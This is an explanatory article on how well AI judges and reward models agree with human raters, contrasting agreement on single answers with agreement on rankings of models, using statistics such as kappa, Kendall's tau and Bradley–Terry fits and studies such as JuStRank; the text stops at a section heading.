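# Instance-Level and System-Level Agreement in Evaluating AI Judges

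## What does it mean to agree with people about answers, and about models?

An AI judge is a model that grades the answers of other AI models. Some judges are general-purpose language models that receive a question, an answer and an instruction to rate the answer. Others are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to give answers a numerical score. People use judges because many of the tasks they give language models, such as drafting a letter or summarising a court ruling, have no answer key, and because human readers are slow and expensive. Anyone who relies on a judge will want to know how well its ratings match those people would have given.

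A judge can agree with people about which answer to a given prompt is better, or about which model is better when its verdicts are averaged over all the prompts. In *JuStRank*, a study of judges as rankers of models, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out that neither kind of agreement guarantees the other. A judge that is very good on single answers can still rank models wrongly, and one that is mediocre on single answers can rank models well.

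### From single verdicts to a leaderboard

A *system* is a model, or a pipeline built around one, whose answers the judge grades. An *instance* is one item for the judge to assess, either a single answer or a pair of answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user typed).

In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, such as a number from 0 to 100 or a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of AI judges. Pointwise grading can miss small differences between answers, but pairwise comparison can require many more judgments because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.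 The order of the answers also sways many judges, so a careful evaluator runs each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

The JuStRank experiment covered 63 systems and 500 prompts, which made 31,500 answers for each judge to mark. Comparing every pair of systems on every prompt, in both orders, would have taken nearly two million verdicts per judge. So Gera and colleagues had their pairwise judges compare each system with a single reference model, an early version of GPT-4.

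Aggregation turns these verdicts into one score per system. The simplest method takes the mean of a system's marks. Another uses the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the system's answer is judged better. The two methods can rank systems differently. Suppose system A scores 8 against B's 7 on seven prompts, and 2 against B's 9 on the other three. A has a win rate of 70%, but its mean is 6.2 and B's is 7.6. Which system is better depends on whether one cares about how often it wins or by how much.

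A win rate also depends on the opposition. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, some pairs of systems never meet, and a system that happened to face weak opponents would look stronger than it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each system a positive strength, *a* for system A and *b* for system B, and sets

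P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. If A and B are the only systems and A wins 70% of the time, the ratio of A's strength to B's is 7 to 3. With more systems, a win over a strong opponent raises a system's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one.

When every system is compared with every other equally often, the correction makes little difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that Bradley–Terry and the win rate gave mostly the same rankings from plain win-or-lose comparisons. In the JuStRank data, the choice of aggregation method had no significant effect on how well a judge's ranking matched the human one. The choice of judge model and the way of asking for a verdict both mattered a great deal.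 Medians are the exception because language models tend to give the same few scores, so many systems end up with the same median and the method cannot separate them.

### The same win rate from different verdicts

Instance-level agreement is how often, or how closely, a judge's verdicts on single instances match human verdicts on the same instances. System-level agreement is how closely the ranking of systems based on the judge's verdicts matches the ranking based on human verdicts. In a small example that shows the difference, two systems, A and B, each answer ten prompts, and both people and a judge say which answer to each prompt is better.

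| | Prompts 1–3 | Prompts 4–7 | Prompts 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer | A | A | B |
| Judge prefers | B | A | A |
| Same verdict? | no | yes | no |

Suppose people prefer model A to model B on seven prompts out of ten, and an AI judge also prefers A on seven, but the two agree on only four prompts. The judge wrongly picks B three times and wrongly picks A three times, so its mistakes cancel out in the totals. Both sets of verdicts give A a 70% win rate, rank it first, and produce the same strengths in a Bradley–Terry fit. The win rates alone don't show how often the verdicts match, which could be on four, six, eight or all ten prompts.

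Four out of ten is worse than it sounds, because two raters who both lean towards A will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa takes this luck out:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here *p* is the share of instances on which the raters agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree if each gave each verdict at their usual rate but decided every case independently. In the example *c* is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about −0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge does worse than a coin weighted 70 to 30 in favour of A.

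Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. If 95% of answers are harmless and a judge passes everything, it agrees with people 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this kind of gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement among safety judges, and warns that raw figures can make them look much more consistent than they are. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a milder gap when it compared judges with the majority vote of three experts. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' overall preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. With only 100 samples, this is weak evidence about which judge is better (the paper puts a margin of about 0.20 on the kappa of a majority vote among its judges). It still shows that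 raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

The treatment of ties can change the figure just as much. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a random question. In the first round of their test, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When they kept ties in, and counted any verdict that flipped with the order of the answers as a tie, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random guessing would score 50% under the first rule and 33% under the second. Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in win rate between the two systems widened. An instance-level figure therefore depends on the answers chosen for the test as well as on the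 judge, and almost any judge will score well if most of the pairs are lopsided.

Correlation between marks is a looser standard than kappa. A judge that marks every answer one point lower than people do has a correlation of 1 with them but never gives the same mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both measures. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed the kappa test, which compared them with the average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators.

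### Comparing two rankings

At the system level the things to compare are two orderings of the same systems. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With *C* pairs ordered alike and *D* pairs ordered oppositely, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Spearman's rho looks at how far each system has moved. If *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems, then, again without ties,

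ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Tau and rho both run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, but they can give different values for the same rankings. Suppose people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Five of the six pairs agree, so tau is 0.67, while rho is 0.80. A tau of 0.80 would mean that the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The ten-prompt example has only two systems and hence one pair, so tau can only be 1 or −1. It is 1, but a perfect score is weak evidence of agreement when there are so few systems to rank.

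Evaluators also use tau on single answers, where ties cause trouble. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) describe six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer reproduces the four zeros but swaps the last two scores, so it gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another gives scores from 0 to 5 and misses all six tied pairs. The standard version of tau for tied data rates the two scorers almost equally, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose using pairwise accuracy instead, with credit for correctly predicted ties, which gives 0.93 and 0.60. The problem rarely arises for whole systems, because two averages over hundreds of answers are almost never equal.

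Calculating kappa requires a human verdict and a judge verdict on the same instance, but comparing rankings does not. JuStRank took its human ranking from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which were published without the prompts or answers. The judges graded answers to a separate set of prompts, designed to resemble the ones behind the votes. So system-level correlation can be high even when nobody has checked any of the judge's individual verdicts.

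### Three correlations under similar names

When judges and people both give numerical marks, the data form a grid with one row per prompt and one column per system. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same grid can yield many different correlations, three of which matter here.

The correlation across system averages compares the judge's mean for each column with the human mean. This is the usual system-level measure, as described in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026). The pooled correlation ignores rows and columns and compares all the marks at once. Within-prompt agreement checks, for each row, whether the judge orders the answers to that prompt as people do, and averages the results over prompts.

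A hypothetical grid shows how far agreement about answers and agreement about models can diverge. Three systems each answer an easy, a medium and a hard prompt, and each cell gives the human score followed by the judge's.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 9 / 7 | 8 / 8 | 7 / 9 |
| Middling prompt | 6 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 6 |
| Hard prompt | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 |

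On every prompt, the judge ranks the answers in exactly the reverse of people's order, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. It also ranks the systems in reverse, and the correlation across system averages is −1. The pooled correlation is still 0.8 because the judge, like people, scores answers to hard prompts lower than answers to easy ones.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) splits each mark into the average for its prompt and a remainder specific to the answer. Pooled correlation mixes the two parts, while within-prompt correlation uses only the remainders. The two correlations differ in real data as well, and one judge in the study had a pooled correlation of 0.47 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. A judge can also rank systems correctly while getting most prompts wrong, as in the ten-prompt example.

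Gao, Hu and colleagues tested these measures with 32 automatic scorers on 30 datasets. Pooled correlation was the best at telling scorers apart and ranked them most consistently, while correlation across system averages was the worst at both. The system-level measure is weak because it uses only as many points as there are systems, often a dozen or so. But the result isn't a good reason to rely on pooled correlation, because it may reliably separate scorers by how well they track which prompts are hard, and that doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

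Machine translation researchers made this distinction long before language models became judges. Their annual evaluation campaign, WMT, has for more than a decade tested automatic metrics at both the "system level" and the "segment level", which means on single translations, usually of a sentence. The results could differ sharply. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, correlated above 0.9 with human judgment for systems translating into English but below 0.5 for single segments. However, "segment level" can refer to either pooled or within-prompt correlation, and WMT has switched between them from year to year. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) calls the pooled version "global" and the within-prompt version "segment-wise", while Deutsch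 and colleagues call them "no grouping" and "group by item".

### What people use judges for

Whether instance-level or system-level agreement matters depends on how the judge is used. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena Hard use a judge to rank models, so the judge has to put the models in the right order, even if it disagrees with people on individual prompts.

Other developers use the judge's verdicts on individual answers. In best-of-n selection, they sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest, so the result depends on within-prompt agreement. When a judge approves or flags answers one at a time, it has no other answer to compare against, so its scores also need to mean the same thing across prompts.

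Judges also supply training signals. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a judge checks a model's output against a list of criteria, and the result becomes the reward the model learns from. The verdicts therefore change the model being judged, and the model's answers late in training may be quite unlike those used to measure the judge's agreement with people.

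## Are the judges best at single answers also the best at ranking models?

The few studies that have compared several judges at both levels, scoring single answers and ranking models, found that the order of the judges changes from one level to the other. How much it changes is harder to say, because the largest of these studies used different data for each level. Someone who needs a judge for a leaderboard will probably choose one using a benchmark that tests judges on single answers, since most benchmarks of judges do, and the judge that does best there may not be the best at ranking models.

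### The first signs of a gap

The gap between instance-level and system-level agreement appeared almost as soon as researchers began to use language models as judges. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced crowdworkers with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models and prompts. Given two answers to the same instruction, the pool picked the one that a majority of three crowdworkers preferred 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a crowdworker left out of the vote. Dubois and colleagues then ranked models and training methods by their win rate against a fixed OpenAI model. The simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and differed only in the order within two pairs of neighbours.

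The 65% and the 0.98 come from different tests, though. To imitate the whole process of developing a model, Dubois and colleagues trained each method twice, once on simulated preferences and once on human ones. Simulated annotators graded the first version and people graded the second. Only the ready-made models, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, were the same in both rankings, and without them the correlation was 0.94. The two correlations measure how well a simulated pipeline predicts the outcome of a human one, which is a harder test than ranking a fixed set of answers. Both come from a single pool of judges, so they can't show whether judges who are better at single answers are also better at ranking models.

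*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 judges at both levels on a task where people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers, and each judge marked every answer right or wrong. The paper measured agreement on single answers with Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100. Individual people scored about 96 against the majority of three human annotators. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, scored in the high 80s. The smaller Mistral 7B scored 66, and a string match that passes any answer containing a reference answer scored 64.

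Yet the string match ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rho of 0.99, and Mistral 7B reached 0.98. Both ranked the models as well as GPT-4 Turbo did and better than the large Llama judges, which were far more accurate on single answers. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone too low but still ranks the class correctly.

The judges ranked only nine models, ranging from a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. One swap between neighbours only lowers rho to 0.98, so the best rankings may differ by just a swap or two. The string match also worked because the questions had short answers. An open-ended request, such as drafting a letter, would give it nothing to match. Someone who wanted to know how many questions a model had answered correctly would still need the better judge. The judges in the high 80s gave scores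 within 5 points of the human scores, while the string match and Mistral 7B were further off.

Translation researchers found a similar gap when they first used GPT models as metrics. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) reports that a metric built on GPT-4 reached 89.8% accuracy at the system level. On single segments, its Kendall's tau was only 0.36 to 0.38, depending on the language pair, slightly behind the best metrics of the time. A second version, which worked without a reference translation, was less accurate at the system level (87.6%) but had a higher segment-level tau for two of the three language pairs (0.40 and 0.41).

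Deutsch and colleagues showed that tau handles ties badly. No two systems in the test tied, but segments often did, and the paper suggests that these ties lowered the segment-level figures.

### JuStRank: 48 judges and one human ranking

Gera and colleagues published JuStRank, a much larger test of judges as rankers, at the ACL conference in July 2025. It covers 48 judge set-ups. Eight are reward models, and the other 40 come from ten language models that each judged answers in four ways. Each model gave answers a mark from 0 to 100, assigned them one of five labels, said yes or no to whether they were good, and compared them with GPT-4's answers on a five-step scale. For the yes-or-no verdicts, the score was the probability of "yes". Each set-up scored the same 31,500 answers, for about 1.5 million scores in all.

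Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels came closest to the Chatbot Arena ranking. Its tau was 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of the pairs of systems as the Arena's voters did. GPT-4o and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, both reached 0.82, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters reached 0.81. ArmoRM and Skywork, two other reward models with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.80 and 0.79.

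Developers train reward models to choose between single answers, so instance-level training can produce a good ranker of systems, but it doesn't always. Eurus-RM-7b, a reward model of nearly the same size, reached a tau of only 0.64. Size made little difference within the InternLM2 family, whose reward models with 7 billion and 20 billion parameters both had a tau of about 0.73.

Gera and colleagues plotted each judge's tau against its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark on which a judge picks the better of two answers. Judges with higher accuracy were not always better at ranking systems. The plot rescales both measures so that the worst judge gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can make small differences look large.

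The two tests also differ in several ways besides level. RewardBench has its own prompts and answers, so a judge may do better on one test because the material happens to suit it. The language-model judges also had different instructions in the two tests. For this comparison, Gera and colleagues used the set-up in which the judge compares each answer with GPT-4's, because it most resembles RewardBench, but it works poorly for some judges. GPT-4o-mini had a tau of 0.66 with this set-up and 0.80 when it scored answers from 0 to 100. Gera and colleagues also point out that developers of reward models aim to do well on RewardBench, and that some newer models may fit that benchmark a little too closely.

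The human ranking also comes from Arena voters who saw different prompts and answers than the judges did. A judge could assess every answer correctly and still fall short of a perfect tau, because a system may do better on one set than on the other. JuStRank is good evidence about which set-ups can reproduce the Arena ranking, but weaker evidence about how much the order of the judges changes solely because they are tested on ranking systems rather than on judging single answers.

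### Decisiveness and bias

Accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not which systems the errors affect. To examine this, Gera and colleagues calculated win rates for pairs of systems. They compared the judges' win rates with human win rates from the Arena for the 968 pairs that had both, and found two traits that vary from judge to judge.

The first is decisiveness. Where voters preferred the stronger system in about 80% of comparisons, the Llama judge with 405 billion parameters tended to prefer it in more than 90%. If one plots a decisive judge's win rates against the human ones, the points form an S-shaped curve, with the judge's values closer to 0 and 1. To measure how steep the S is, Gera and colleagues fitted a curve with one adjustable number, α:

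F(x; α) = ∫₀ˣ [t(1 − t)]^(α−1) dt / ∫₀¹ [t(1 − t)]^(α−1) dt

Here *x* is the human win rate and *F* is the win rate that the curve predicts for the judge. When α is 1, the two win rates are equal. When α is 2, a human win rate of 0.80 becomes 0.90 for the judge, and when α is 5 it becomes 0.98. An α below 1 means that the judge's win rates are closer to 50% than the human win rates.

The second trait is system-specific bias, the tendency to favour or penalise particular systems. One could measure it as the average gap between the judge's win rates for a system and the human ones, but then a decisive judge would seem to favour every strong system and penalise every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore compared the judge's win rate with the value on its fitted curve:

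B(s) = average over opponents *o* of [judge's win rate of *s* against *o* − F(human win rate of *s* against *o*; α)]

If people prefer system A to system B in 80% of comparisons and the judge has an α of 2, the curve predicts that the judge will prefer A in 90%. If the judge prefers A in 95%, the extra five points count as bias towards A. Averaging such gaps over all of A's opponents gives B(A), and the standard deviation of these averages across all the systems is the judge's overall bias, δ. A judge with a δ of zero would treat every system as its curve predicts.

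The table shows some of the results, with tau calculated from Bradley–Terry rankings.

| Judge and form of verdict | Tau | Decisiveness (α) | Bias (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, five labels | 0.82 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reward model | 0.82 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| GPT-4o, five labels | 0.77 | 5.49 | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, comparison with GPT-4 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.140 |
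| Mistral Large, yes or no | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

Across the 48 set-ups, tau had a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and −0.56 with bias. The two traits were almost unrelated (−0.07), so a linear fit with both would account for a little under 60% of the variation in tau. One trait alone is not enough, since neither the most decisive set-up (GPT-4o with five labels) nor the least biased (Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no verdicts) was among the best rankers.

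It isn't obvious why decisive judges should rank systems better, though extreme win rates do make it easier to tell from a small number of answers which system is stronger. Gera and colleagues suggest that the S-shape may arise because the Arena's votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls the human win rates towards 50%, or because the judges rely on superficial signs that an answer comes from a strong system. The differences between judges favour the second explanation, but the data aren't conclusive. A judge that often picks at random will also have win rates near 50% and hence a low α, so decisiveness probably depends partly on how few random errors a judge makes.

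Some negative correlation between bias and tau was to be expected, because Gera and colleagues calculated both from Arena votes, and a judge whose win rates for particular systems differ from the Arena's will usually misplace those systems in the ranking too. The 48 set-ups are also not independent, since 40 of them come from the same ten models.

A judge can rank systems well even when its win rates are far from the human ones, if it picks the same winners as people. In the Bradley–Terry results, tau had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of system pairs on which the judge and people picked the same winner, but only −0.19 with the average squared gap between the judge's and people's win rates.

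Many judges were biased towards or against the same systems. Most of them overrated Athene-70B, and many put it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, an early version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Using several judges would not have corrected these errors, because most of the judges made them. Gera and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured answers from their own underlying model. Of the 20 set-ups they could test, four showed a significant preference, and three of those were based on Llama-3-70B.

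### How the test changes the order of the judges

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao and colleagues tested 12 judges on 18 systems, again with Chatbot Arena as the human reference. They used fewer systems than JuStRank but varied more of the procedure. The judges ranged from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o, and the prompts came from two leaderboards, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and Arena Hard (500). The judges scored each answer from 0 to 9, picked the better of two answers, or compared two answers on a five-point scale.

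The table shows the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking for three of the judges. The rankings in the first results column come from each system's mean mark. Those in the second come from a Bradley–Terry model that counts the higher of two marks as a win, and those in the last two come from the same model fitted to direct comparisons.

| Judge | Prompts | Marks, mean | Marks as wins | Plain comparison | Five-point comparison |
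|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Arena Hard | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Arena Hard | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | AlpacaEval | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Arena Hard | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

With plain comparisons, all 12 judges came closer to the human ranking on the Arena Hard prompts than on the AlpacaEval prompts. Arena Hard did not give the higher correlation in every case, despite the paper's claim that it always does. When Llama-3.1-70B's marks are treated as wins, for example, the correlation falls from 0.88 on AlpacaEval to 0.72 on Arena Hard. Part of Arena Hard's advantage may come from the choice of human ranking, because its designers selected prompts that resemble the harder ones on Chatbot Arena.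 A human ranking based on other kinds of prompts might have favoured AlpacaEval.

The order of the judges also changed with the choice of prompts, even at the same level. Qwen2.5-72B ranked eighth of the 12 on AlpacaEval and fourth on Arena Hard. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two orders, but the ranks it lists give about 0.90. The orders are similar by either figure, which provides a baseline for comparing the effect of changing the level.

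How a judge gave its verdict mattered less for the strongest judges than for the weaker ones. On Arena Hard, GPT-4-turbo did about equally well scoring answers and comparing them. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.17 when its scores were averaged and 0.67 when it simply chose the better of two answers. Comparing answers on a five-point scale usually worked less well than simply choosing one, perhaps because weaker models have trouble following the more complicated instructions. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception on Arena Hard, where the five-point scale raised its correlation from 0.84 to 0.92.

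These results may explain an apparent conflict with JuStRank, in which marks and labels produced better rankings than comparisons did. The average tau was 0.75 for numerical marks, 0.74 for labels, 0.71 for comparisons and 0.68 for yes-or-no probabilities. JuStRank's comparisons used a five-step scale and a single reference model. Gao and colleagues found that plain comparisons against a single reference worked well for most strong judges, so the five-step scale may be why JuStRank's comparisons did worse. No one has tested this explanation directly.

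The aggregation method can matter a great deal for one judge even if it makes little difference on average. When a judge gives nearly every answer a similar mark, the systems' means are almost equal and give little indication of which system is better. Treating each small difference as a win or a loss keeps more of the information, and doing so raised Llama-3.1-70B from 0.56 to 0.88 on AlpacaEval. The same conversion lowered Mixtral-8x7B from 0.67 to 0.27 on Arena Hard. Similarly, in JuStRank, Mistral Large, judging by yes-or-no probabilities, had a tau of 0.73 with averaged scores but 0.37 with a Bradley–Terry model. Its probabilities were mostly very close to 0 or 1, and the Bradley–Terry fit counts even a tiny difference between two of them as a full win.

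Gao and colleagues also found that when they allowed only as many comparisons as it takes to mark every answer once, using more prompts gave better rankings than making more comparisons on each prompt. For most strong judges, a stronger reference model tended to give a worse ranking, even though using a strong reference is common practice.

### The same answers at both levels

RewardBench and Chatbot Arena differ in their prompts, answers and human raters as well as in the level they measure. Gao and colleagues removed the first three differences by using human verdicts from AlpacaFarm, where each answer is labeled with which of 22 systems wrote it.

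Gao and colleagues first ranked the 12 judges by how often each one picked the answer that people preferred. They then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the human verdicts and another to each judge's verdicts to rank the 22 systems. They ranked the judges a second time by how closely each judge's ranking of the systems matched the human one. The two rankings of the judges differed substantially, even though both calculations used the same prompts, systems and human verdicts and differed only in how they aggregated them.

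Changing the dataset affected the order of the judges less than moving from single answers to whole systems did. The system-level order on the AlpacaFarm data was very similar to the one Gao and colleagues found using the Arena ranking, although the prompts, systems and people were all different. A judge's ability to rank systems on one dataset therefore seems to predict its ability to rank them on another better than its accuracy on single answers does.

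This is the most direct evidence that the level itself changes which judge looks best, but it comes from only 12 judges, so a few changes in rank can substantially alter the correlation. The human verdicts are also noisy, since the crowdworkers' agreement rate was only 66%. If the strong judges all have about the same accuracy on such data, their order at the instance level is partly luck, and the two orders could differ even if the same judges were really the best at both tasks. A larger set of more reliable human verdicts would help show whether the difference is real.

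The choice of answers in an instance-level test also matters. Gao and colleagues ranked the judges by their accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with one part drawn from real systems and another produced with adversarial techniques. The judges' order on the real answers was closer to their order as rankers of systems than their order on the adversarial answers was. This is plausible because leaderboards consist of answers from real systems, which may rarely contain the kinds of traps found in the adversarial part. Someone who has to use instance-level results to choose a judge for ranking systems would do better with tests that use answers from real systems.

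### When the systems are close

A high correlation over a wide range of systems can come mostly from pairs that are easy to order. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of systems whose Arena ratings differed by less than a chosen limit. They also left out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so that judges would not be penalized on pairs that had no clear order in the human votes. They then gradually lowered the limit until only the closest 5% of pairs remained.

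Almost every judge got sharply worse at ranking systems that were closer in rating. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 25 points on a 100-point scale when the comparison included only pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. A 40-point gap is similar to the one between Qwen1.5-72B and an early GPT-4, and on the Arena's scale it means that people prefer the better system in about 56% of comparisons.

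The decline affected both strong and weak judges, so choosing a judge near the top of either kind of benchmark doesn't avoid it. It matters most to developers who use a judge to compare versions of the same model, because such versions often perform about equally well. A correlation calculated over 18 very different systems may greatly overstate how reliably the judge can rank those versions.

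## How can a judge that errs on many answers still rank models correctly?

A judge that errs on many answers can still rank models correctly if it is right more often than wrong and its errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Its mistakes then make the better model's lead look smaller but don't reverse it. A smaller lead is harder to detect, so the judge needs more prompts than an error-free one, and many more when two models are close.

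### How random errors cancel

Suppose that one of the two answers to each prompt really is better, and that system A wrote the better one on a share *w* of prompts. The judge picks the better answer with probability *a*, whichever system wrote it. It then prefers A either because A's answer is better and the judge is right, which happens on a share *wa* of prompts, or because B's answer is better and the judge is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

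judged win rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

The last bracket is A's true lead over an even split, and the judge's errors multiply it by 2*a* − 1. This factor is 1 for a judge that makes no errors and 0 for one that tosses a coin. For any judge in between, the lead shrinks but keeps its sign.

If a judge is right 65% of the time and system A truly wins on 60% of prompts, the factor is 0.3, so A's lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 3 and its judged win rate is 53%. Over 1,000 prompts, the judge would make about 350 mistakes. About 210 would turn A's wins into losses and about 140 would turn its losses into wins, leaving A with about 530 wins instead of 600. The errors cancel only in part because A has more wins than losses to flip, but A still wins more than half the prompts.

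With a limited number of prompts, luck can hide a 3-point lead. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5/√*n* for *n* comparisons, and the expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / lead)²

That is about 1,070 comparisons for the judge in the example and about 96 for an error-free judge. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of systems.

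| A's true win rate | Judged win rate | Comparisons, error-free judge | Comparisons, judge right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 24 | 270 |
| 60% | 53% | 96 | 1,070 |
| 55% | 51.5% | 380 | 4,270 |

If a judge is right with probability *a*, its errors multiply the number of comparisons needed by 1/(2*a* − 1)². This factor is about 2.8 for a judge that is right 80% of the time, 11 at 65%, and 100 at 55%. With the minimum number of comparisons, the verdicts put model A ahead in about 97.5% of samples, but the lead is statistically significant in only about half of all samples.

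If two systems were compared directly on Arena Hard's 500 prompts, the 65% judge would order them correctly about 91% of the time when the true split is 60–40, and about 75% of the time when it is 55–45. Random error could therefore explain part of the drop that Gao and colleagues found when they compared only systems with similar ratings.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the judge is equally accurate whichever system wrote the better answer. If the judge is right more often when A's answer is better, A's judged lead is too large. If it is right more often when B's answer is better, the judged ranking can be wrong however many prompts there are. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent, so a thousand variations on one question would count for much less than a thousand different questions. Finally, it assumes there are no ties. If the judge declares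 ties equally often whichever answer is better, and each tie counts as half a win, a judge that ties on 20% of prompts needs 25% more comparisons.

A judge's errors can be random across prompts even if it gives the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and ran some of the comparisons three times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated pair, yet its kappa with the human votes was only 0.30. Repeating a comparison doesn't remove such a judge's errors, which can cancel only across different prompts.

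### Human votes are noisy too

Nobody can observe *a* directly. Evaluators usually measure how often a judge agrees with a human vote, and a single voter can misread an answer, click carelessly or have unusual taste. Let *h* be the probability that a voter picks the answer most people would prefer. If the voter's errors and the judge's are independent, they agree with probability

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

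A judge that is right 80% of the time and a voter who is right 75% of the time would agree on 65% of comparisons if their errors are independent. The judge would need about 270 comparisons to separate the systems in the 60–40 example, while human votes would need about 380, even though the judge disagrees with 35% of those votes. Someone who mistook the 65% agreement for the judge's accuracy would expect the judge to need 1,070.

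If voters and the judge make the same mistakes, such as favoring long answers too much, their agreement overstates how often the judge is right.

Han and Kim's data suggest that noise in human votes is part of the reason a judge can disagree with many votes and still rank systems well. Their five judges had a median kappa of only 0.22 with the votes on 4,000 Arena comparisons. Yet Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both ranked the nine systems with a tau of 0.89, and on most pairs of systems they needed no more verdicts than people needed votes. Three low-cost judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This could be because voters sometimes picked the worse answer and every competent judge disagreed, or because the judges share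 a taste that voters don't have. With one vote per comparison, Han and Kim could not tell which explanation was right.

They also tested the random-error account. For each judge, they simulated another with the same rates of ties and of agreement with the votes, but with its disagreements placed at random. All five real judges had a tau within the range their simulations produced, including GPT-6 Luna, whose tau was just 0.17. This is weak support for the account, because the ranges are wide with only nine systems and because a separate analysis in the paper found that the judges favoured some companies' models.

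Differences in taste can also make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's in 60% of votes. Voters might all agree on every prompt and prefer A's answer on 60% of them, or they might split 60/40 in favor of A on every prompt. A judge that always picks the answer most people prefer would give A a win rate of 60% in the first case and 100% in the second. In the second case, a handful of verdicts would be enough to rank the systems, even though the judge agrees with a randomly chosen voter only 60% of the time.

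Real votes probably lie between the two cases. Random error can only pull a judge's win rates towards 50%, so it can't explain the decisive judges in JuStRank, but a tendency to follow majority taste could.

### What happened when people disagreed about search results

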